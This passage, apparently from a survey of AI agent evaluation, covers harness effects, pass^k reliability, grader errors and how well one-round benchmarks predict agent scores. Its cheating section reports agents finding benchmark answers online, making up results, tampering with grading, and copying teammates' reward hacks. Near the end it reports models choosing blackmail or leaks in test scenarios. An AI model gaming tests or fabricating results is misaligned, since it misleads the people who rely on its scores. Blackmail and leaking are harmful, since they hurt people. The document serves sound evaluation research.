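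Harnesses built for one benchmark usually score higher than a general-purpose one. The specialised harness scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on a set of software repair tasks, and in 9 of 12 on a test of reproducing research papers. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

A harness's instructions can also contradict the benchmark's. In AssistantBench, whose questions require searching the web, agents are supposed to return an empty answer if they can't find the information. The harness's instructions were to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful, so some models explained why they had no answer, and the explanation counted as their answer.

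The model behind a given name can vary. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice, and that resellers may supply compressed versions under the same name. The score also depends on the reasoning setting. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning left accuracy the same or lowered it, though it mostly helped Astra in the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of the typical harness effect from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. Swapping one strong harness for another with the same model changed the share of tasks passed by 4.9 to 7.2 percentage points, while swapping the model made about three times as much difference. Much larger gaps, such as GPT-4o's on WebArena, probably come from comparing a weak harness with a strong one.

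The step budget affects an agent's score when it stops agents that would otherwise have finished, as it did with the small model trained on TextWorld games. Once agents have enough steps to finish, extra steps mostly use more compute.

### Chance

An agent can fail a task and then complete it on the next attempt with nothing changed, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts succeed with probability $p^k$. An agent with a 70% success rate on a task would complete it five times in a row only about 17% of the time.

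τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated airline and shop customers, made this a standard measure. A company that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to work every time, and a single attempt per task can't show that. The measure, pass<sup>k</sup>, averages over the $m$ tasks in the benchmark, each with its own success probability $p_i$:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i^k$$

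Averaging over tasks matters because agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in reliability. These three invented agents all have a success rate of 70%.

| Agent | Succeeds at least once in five attempts | Succeeds in all five |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves 70% of the tasks and never the others | 70% | 70% |
| Solves half of the tasks 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time | 97% | 40% |
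| Solves every task 70% of the time | 99.8% | 17% |

In practice, testers don't know $p_i$. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, they can estimate $p_i^k$ as the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ all succeeded:

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With four successes in five attempts and $k = 2$, this gives 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate gives 64%, but that method overestimates on average.

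Agents can be quite inconsistent on real tasks. In the planning experiment by Zambrano and colleagues, agents with plans succeeded in 34% to 85% of their runs on the hard WebArena tasks they could solve at all, depending on the models and the format of the plan. Agents had failed repeatedly on those tasks, so they are probably more consistent on ordinary ones.

Gan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 written procedures for the tasks in WebArena-Lite, a 165-task selection from WebArena, but had no procedure for 22 of them. On those 22, the runs with and without procedures used essentially the same set-up, which made them a small, unplanned repeat test. With 15 steps, the agent completed five of the 22 tasks in each run, but one task went from failure to success and another from success to failure.

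When an agent attempts each of $n$ tasks once and succeeds on a share $p$, the score varies between identical runs by a standard deviation of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 70% score has a standard deviation of 1.6 points on WebArena's 812 tasks and 2.6 points on Online-Mind2Web's 300. The difference between two agents' scores has a standard deviation of up to 3.7 points on Online-Mind2Web, so a five-point lead there in single runs could be luck.

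Running every task several times reduces the noise but is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues paid over $450 on average to test one model once on Online-Mind2Web, so five attempts per task would cost more than $2,250. They skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because they estimated one round would cost about $20,000.

### Grader errors

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues checked 150 public trajectories that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed each trajectory, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the trajectories, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. Of the 150 failures, 23 (15.3%) were not the agent's fault.

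| Benchmark | Failures checked | Agent had done the task | Task was impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena (office software) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (questions about the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |

An agent's score can also depend on errors in the grader, the task or the environment. A WebArena agent correctly listed the five posts in a forum's top ten that recommended a single book, but the grader marked the answer wrong. WorkArena's grader, which checks database records instead of matching text, made no mistakes in this sample. An OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, search engines returned errors or human-verification checks.

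The samples are small. Five wrong verdicts out of 23 on WebArena is 22%, but the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 42%. The share also depends on how good the agent is. If a grader can never pass 5% of a benchmark's tasks, those tasks make up a tenth of the failures for an agent that scores 50% and half for an agent that scores 90%. Dong and colleagues' 15.3% therefore can't be used to correct the scores of today's best agents, whose remaining failures may include a higher share of faulty tasks.

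Gan and colleagues reviewed every failure in four complete runs of WebArena-Lite with GPT-5.5. They overturned a verdict only if the state of the site, the screenshots or the answer showed that the agent had met the request. The agent's own notes were not enough. The table gives the number of tasks completed out of 165.

| Step budget | Written procedures | According to the grader | After human review |
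|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 49 | 58 |
| 15 | Yes | 49 | 61 |
| 25 | No | 43 | 57 |
| 25 | Yes | 51 | 63 |

The grader understated success rates by 5.5 to 8.5 points, and the size of the error varied, which distorted comparisons. By its count, an agent without procedures completed six fewer tasks with more steps, but human review reduced that drop to one task. The grader usually missed a success because a correct answer was in the wrong format, the final check missed a successful change to the site, or the agent followed a correct result with an action that the grader didn't accept as an ending. Gan and colleagues recommend publishing the original and corrected scores together.

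Both audits looked only at failures, so their corrections can only raise scores. Graders also pass agents that did not do the task, as WebJudge did with 20 of 300 attempts on Online-Mind2Web. Better evidence comes from SWE-bench, where agents repair real faults in open-source software and automated tests grade the repairs. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. They discarded 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest. A year later, another review found that 26 of those 500 still had tests that accepted wrong repairs. These tests could raise an agent's score by as much as 5.2 percentage points, if it got all 26 tasks wrong in ways the tests missed.

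In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether graders accept correct work and reject incorrect work. For SWE-bench Verified, they submitted the correct repair, an empty one, and the correct repair with one line missing. A person examined every unexpected verdict, and the grader had to give the same verdicts in three repeated runs. These checks exposed faults in the official graders, including that they accepted some wrong solutions, and Zhang and colleagues excluded the affected cases from their own experiments.

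In the main experiment, coding agents wrote new graders. The agents had the task description and starting environment, including its files and data, but no reference solution and no attempts to grade. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement with the official verdicts, and 0 meant the agreement expected by chance. The best system, which also gave the agent written guidance and a library of rules from fields such as airlines and banking, scored 0.79 on a successor to τ-bench but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. Automatically written graders are therefore not yet a reliable replacement for checked ones, at least for complicated software environments.

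### Cheating

A model answering GSM8K questions may have memorised an answer, but it can't tamper with the grader because it only returns text. An agent that can browse the web, edit files and run programs has many more ways to pass without doing the task.

Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their agents' logs for shortcuts. In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent uses information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates. On coding and science tasks, some agents made up plausible results instead of computing them.

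The person who builds an agent's harness can also leak test examples into it. Kapoor and colleagues found that a ready-made τ-bench agent had examples from the test in its prompt, and they had to throw away results from runs they had already paid for.

Zhang and colleagues also cite a demonstration in which a program that solved no tasks scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The grading relied on test results from a part of the system that the agent could change. An agent that cheats on one task in twenty is harder to spot than one with a perfect score.

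The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. As of December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. Small differences between models mean little because the confidence intervals can be wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

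These rates apply to Gray Swan's own scenarios, so one cannot subtract them from a model's score on WebArena or SWE-bench. But they show that two models with equal scores on a test with loopholes may have reached those scores in quite different ways.

Cheating also depends on the set-up. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions and learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Agents working alone rarely did. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again. The same model may therefore cheat much more in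 a harness that lets several agents share their work than it would alone.

Measured rates of cheating are probably too low, because some cheating goes undetected. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read whole trajectories and describes its results as lower bounds, since the monitor can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses them. Detection is reliable for the planted shortcuts, but not for any others that an agent finds.

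### What to publish with a score

To compare two scores, a reader needs to know whether the testers followed the same procedure, and a single percentage doesn't show that. The example entries in this table are invented.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model, access route and reasoning setting | Model X, version of 3 October, from the developer's own service, high reasoning |
| Harness, with any hints about the tasks or sites | Browser Use, version 2, no hints about the sites |
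| Limits on steps, time and spending | 50 steps per attempt, no other limit |
| Tasks and their version | All 300 tasks, October list |
| Attempts per task, with each result | Three attempts: 71.0%, 68.3% and 70.7%; 54% of tasks solved all three times |
| Grader and the errors found in it | WebJudge; reviewers overturned 2 of 50 passes and 6 of 50 failures |
| Cheating | Found in 4 of 900 attempts, all counted as failures |
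| Cost | $410 per attempt at the whole benchmark |

Benchmark results also need to describe failures as well as count them. On a web benchmark, an agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or books a flight with the wrong credit card. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that used the wrong card. Someone choosing an agent for real bookings would want to know which kind of failure is more common.

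Testers can save others a lot of work by publishing their agents' trajectories. Dong and colleagues ran no agents for their audit because earlier researchers had released recordings with every action and screenshot. If those researchers had published only success rates, finding the 23 wrong verdicts would have required running the agents again.

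## Whether one-round scores predict agent scores

If agents need planning and recovery, and one-round benchmarks miss both, the two kinds of test should rank models differently. Researchers check this by correlating the scores of models that have taken both. A correlation of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. Spearman's version compares only the models' ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, then for $n$ models without ties it is

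$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose five models rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on MMLU, and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on WebArena. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how closely they follow a straight line.

### Where the rankings disagree

In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict early in a model's training whether it would make a good agent. They collected published scores for 12 models. The one-round scores, on MMLU, GSM8K and three similar tests, came from the base versions, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The agent scores, on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench (the successor to τ-bench), came from the finished versions. Most of the correlations between the two sets of scores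 were negative, and nearly all were weak. Six models that scored between 86% and 88% on MMLU were spread over 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Base models go through much more training before they become agents, and developers differ in how much of that training involves agent tasks. Some scores were also missing, so many of the correlations come from fewer than 12 models, and a single unusual model can change the sign. GLM-4.5 scored below 80% on GSM8K but did about as well on SWE-bench Verified as two models that scored above 92%. Qin and colleagues also cite high p-values as a sign of weak correlation, but with so few models, data that give a high p-value are compatible with a moderate positive correlation as well as with none.

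Qin and colleagues then wrote 5,982 one-round questions of their own, most of them from successful runs by agents or people. A typical question gives the task and the first steps of a run, and the model must choose the next plan or write the next command. In one example, the agent has just edited some faulty code. The right choice is to rerun the script that reproduces the fault, and the wrong choices are steps from later in the same run. Base models' scores on these questions correlated strongly and positively with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The questions are no more interactive than Mind2Web's, since the model never sees the result of its own choice. Much of what MMLU and GSM8K miss may therefore be the content of agent work, which a one-round test can include.

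Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, compared ten models on three one-round tests of reading very long texts and on 496 agent tasks. The one-round tests should be relevant because agents must handle long inputs as tool descriptions and past steps pile up, but Li and colleagues report weak correlations. Their statistic is strange for this purpose because they took the size of the gap between every pair of models on each test and correlated those gaps, which ignores which model was ahead.

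Based on the published average scores, the rank correlation between the long-text tests and the agent tasks was 0.75 when each task came with only its own tools, and 0.37 when agents had to pick from the tools of every domain at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models on long texts, came fourth in the first set-up and sixth in the second. The models and tasks were the same in both, so how well a one-round test predicts agent scores can depend on how testers set up the agents.

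Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVQA*, reported a rank correlation of 0.59 between their benchmark and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Correlations with two tests of understanding images and charts were 0.67 and 0.44. These comparisons used a subset of the 22 models they tested. They conclude that strong results on general tests do not reliably predict skill as an agent.

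But AgentVQA is itself a one-round test, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about screenshots, videos, games and robot scenes. The figure of 0.59 therefore comes from comparing two one-round tests, one of them entirely in text, and provides little evidence about interaction. The rankings are also noisy, because Gupta and colleagues used only 150 GPQA questions. If a model gets 80% of them right, its score has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

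One comparison used an interactive benchmark, SpatialWorld, in which agents act in simulated spaces. Across 12 models, SpatialWorld scores had a rank correlation of 0.895 with scores on AgentVQA's spatial planning questions, and a lower one with scores on its questions from other domains. One-round questions again predicted interactive results well when they covered the same subject.

### Where the rankings agree

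Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds much more agreement across many benchmarks, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between two in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The first sum captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, including 0.30 for GPQA-Diamond, 0.27 for a set of games called Balrog and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. So a model that does well on science questions tends to do well at repairing software. Krakauer also found strong positive correlations across 39 models and 14 benchmarks.

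The second sum was much smaller, and only borderline significant, but it bears directly on the question here because it separates agent benchmarks from others:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using desktop software | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using desktop software | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
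| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual reasoning | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so the component may reflect what one company chose to train its models for. The analysis covers models from 2025 or earlier, so it isn't evidence that current Claude models are weak at mathematics. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores with the average of the five most similar models' scores, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

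Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why scores rise together. A single underlying ability may govern all the tasks, or developers may work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Both would produce the same correlations, so the existence of a general factor does not show which explanation is correct. In the second case, a developer that neglected agent tasks could release a model with excellent one-round scores and poor agent scores.

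Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, directly test whether scores on a classic one-round benchmark predict agent scores. They ran every model themselves on the same 500 MMLU questions and on GPQA-Diamond, and combined the two scores. Across 20 models, the combined score had a moderate rank correlation of 0.60 with success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. Most of the correlations in *APTBench* have the opposite sign.

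### PACE: choosing the questions that predict best

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, asked how well one-round questions can predict agent scores if researchers pick the questions for that purpose. They started with 19 one-round benchmarks, including MMLU, which hold about 60,000 questions between them. Their 14 models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of four agent benchmarks, they built a predictor in three steps:

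1. They measured how closely the models' results on each question followed the models' order on the agent benchmark.
2. They picked 100 questions. Some had the closest match, and others combined a good match with a large contribution to the overall pattern of differences between models.
3. They fitted a linear formula that turns a model's results on the 100 questions into a predicted agent score.

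To test this, they left out one model, applied the method to the other 13 and predicted the missing model's score. They repeated this for each of the 14 models.

| Agent benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that need web searches and tools) | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
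| SWE-bench Multimodal (software faults with images) | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench (writing tests that expose faults) | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |

The predictions cost less than 1% as much as running the agents. Even with only 25 one-round questions, they had an average error of 4.0 points and a rank correlation of 0.83 with the agents' actual scores.

The formula predicts scores on SWE-bench Verified with the smallest error but ranks the models least accurately. Both results make sense if the 14 models had similar scores. An error of 2.1 points and a Pearson correlation of 0.61 imply that their scores had a standard deviation of only about 3 points. Guessing the average score for every model would then have missed by less than 3 points, so the formula adds little. The ranking also depends on a step that resamples the agent tasks to allow for chance in the scores. When Song and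 colleagues removed that step, the rank correlation fell to 0.39.

With 60,000 candidate questions and 13 models, many irrelevant questions will match the models' order by chance. Song and colleagues demonstrate the problem with Lasso, a standard method that chooses the questions and fits the formula at the same time. On GAIA, Lasso's error was 0.02 points for the models it had been fitted to and 8.6 points for models left out of the fitting. Leaving one model out, as they did for *PACE*, guards against this mistake. It doesn't show how well the formula would work on a new kind of model, which Song and colleagues name as the main limitation.

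All the agent scores came from one harness, OpenHands, and three of the four benchmarks involve software. The results don't show whether selected questions could predict WebArena scores, or scores from a much better or worse harness.

### How both results can be right

Much of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers compared. If the models are all similar, even a strong relation looks weak. Suppose the correlation between two tests is $r$ across all models, and that a study covers only models within a narrow range. If $u$ is the standard deviation of the one-round scores in the study divided by the standard deviation across all models, the expected correlation in the study is

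$$r' = \frac{r u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2 u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.8$ and a quarter of the full spread ($u = 0.25$), the study would find a correlation of only 0.32. This drop matters a lot for leading models because their MMLU and GSM8K scores are now so close together. Six models score between 86% and 88% on MMLU, and their order is almost meaningless because rewording the prompt can move a score by 4 or 5 points.

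Mixing old and new models in one study raises the correlation between any two tests because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. This probably accounts for part of the 0.60 correlation that Wang and colleagues found, as their models ranged from about 28% to 77% on GPQA. A correlation of that size is useful for telling a weak model from a strong one, but much less useful for choosing between two leading models.

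The number of models tested also matters. One of Wang and colleagues' tests, R-Judge, has a model read records of agents' actions and decide whether they were unsafe. In their first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model judged correctly had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. R-Judge also seemed to trade off against a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 in seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 in 18. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, the correlation was at least 0.5 or at most −0.5 in a quarter of the draws.

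The ranges below, calculated with a standard approximation, show how uncertain such correlations are. They would contain the true value about 95% of the time if the models were a random sample, but model samples are never fully random.

| Comparison | Models | Rank correlation | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU and R-Judge, first models | 9 | 0.85 | 0.43 to 0.97 |
| MMLU and R-Judge, more models | 20 | 0.16 | −0.30 to 0.56 |
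| Long texts and agent tasks, own tools | 10 | 0.75 | 0.22 to 0.94 |
| Long texts and agent tasks, all tools | 10 | 0.37 | −0.34 to 0.81 |
| MMLU with GPQA, and τ²-bench | 20 | 0.60 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| AgentVQA's spatial questions and SpatialWorld | 12 | 0.895 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The two ranges for long texts overlap from 0.22 to 0.81, so the fall from 0.75 to 0.37 could be due to chance. *APTBench* has at most 12 models per comparison, so its weak negative correlations don't rule out a true correlation as high as 0.4 or 0.5.

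*PACE* also weights one-round questions differently from a benchmark's published score. An MMLU average gives a question on law the same weight as one on computer science, although the two may relate differently to software repair. The formula in *PACE* can give large weights to questions that track agent scores and zero or even negative weights to others. It needs other models' agent scores to make predictions. *PACE* therefore shows that one-round answers contain information about agent skill, while *APTBench* shows that the usual averages are a poor measure of that skill among similar models.

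### Predicting a score and measuring a skill

A question can predict an agent's score without testing what the agent does. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair and involves only text, but 63 of the 100 questions that *PACE* selected to predict its scores came from two tests of visual puzzles and pictures of web pages. Only seven involved writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already answer the coding questions, so those questions did little to distinguish between models. The visual questions presumably predict the scores because the laboratories with the best software agents had also built the models that were best with images.

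Such a proxy stops working if developers optimize for it. A laboratory could train a model on visual puzzles and raise its predicted software score without making it better at repairing software. Ordinary progress can also make a proxy inaccurate. In spring 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so a formula fitted to those scores would have had almost no variation to fit and could not have predicted GPT-6 Astra's score in September.

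A predicted score also doesn't show why an agent fails. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had tools from every domain, Li and colleagues found that about half of its tool calls on web tasks, and 40% on τ²-bench, went to tools meant for something else. On software repair the figure was about 5%, so its lower score there must have had other causes. A developer would discover the misdirected tool calls only by reading the trajectories, and would fix them by changing which tools the agent can use.

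One-round questions that resemble agent work can reveal some weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues attributed 78% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on the web questions in *AgentVQA* to not finding the right element on the page. But the model answers each question from a prepared screenshot, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it would notice a wrong click and go back.

Predicting an agent's success also doesn't tell us how it will behave. Wang and colleagues put models in fictional situations where they could resort to blackmail or leak information. The combined MMLU and GPQA score, which had a correlation of 0.60 with task success, had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding this behaviour across 21 models. The latter correlation was only −0.16 when they extended the comparison to 40 models, so higher-scoring models may not really behave worse. Individual models still differed widely, with Mistral-Large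 choosing blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%.
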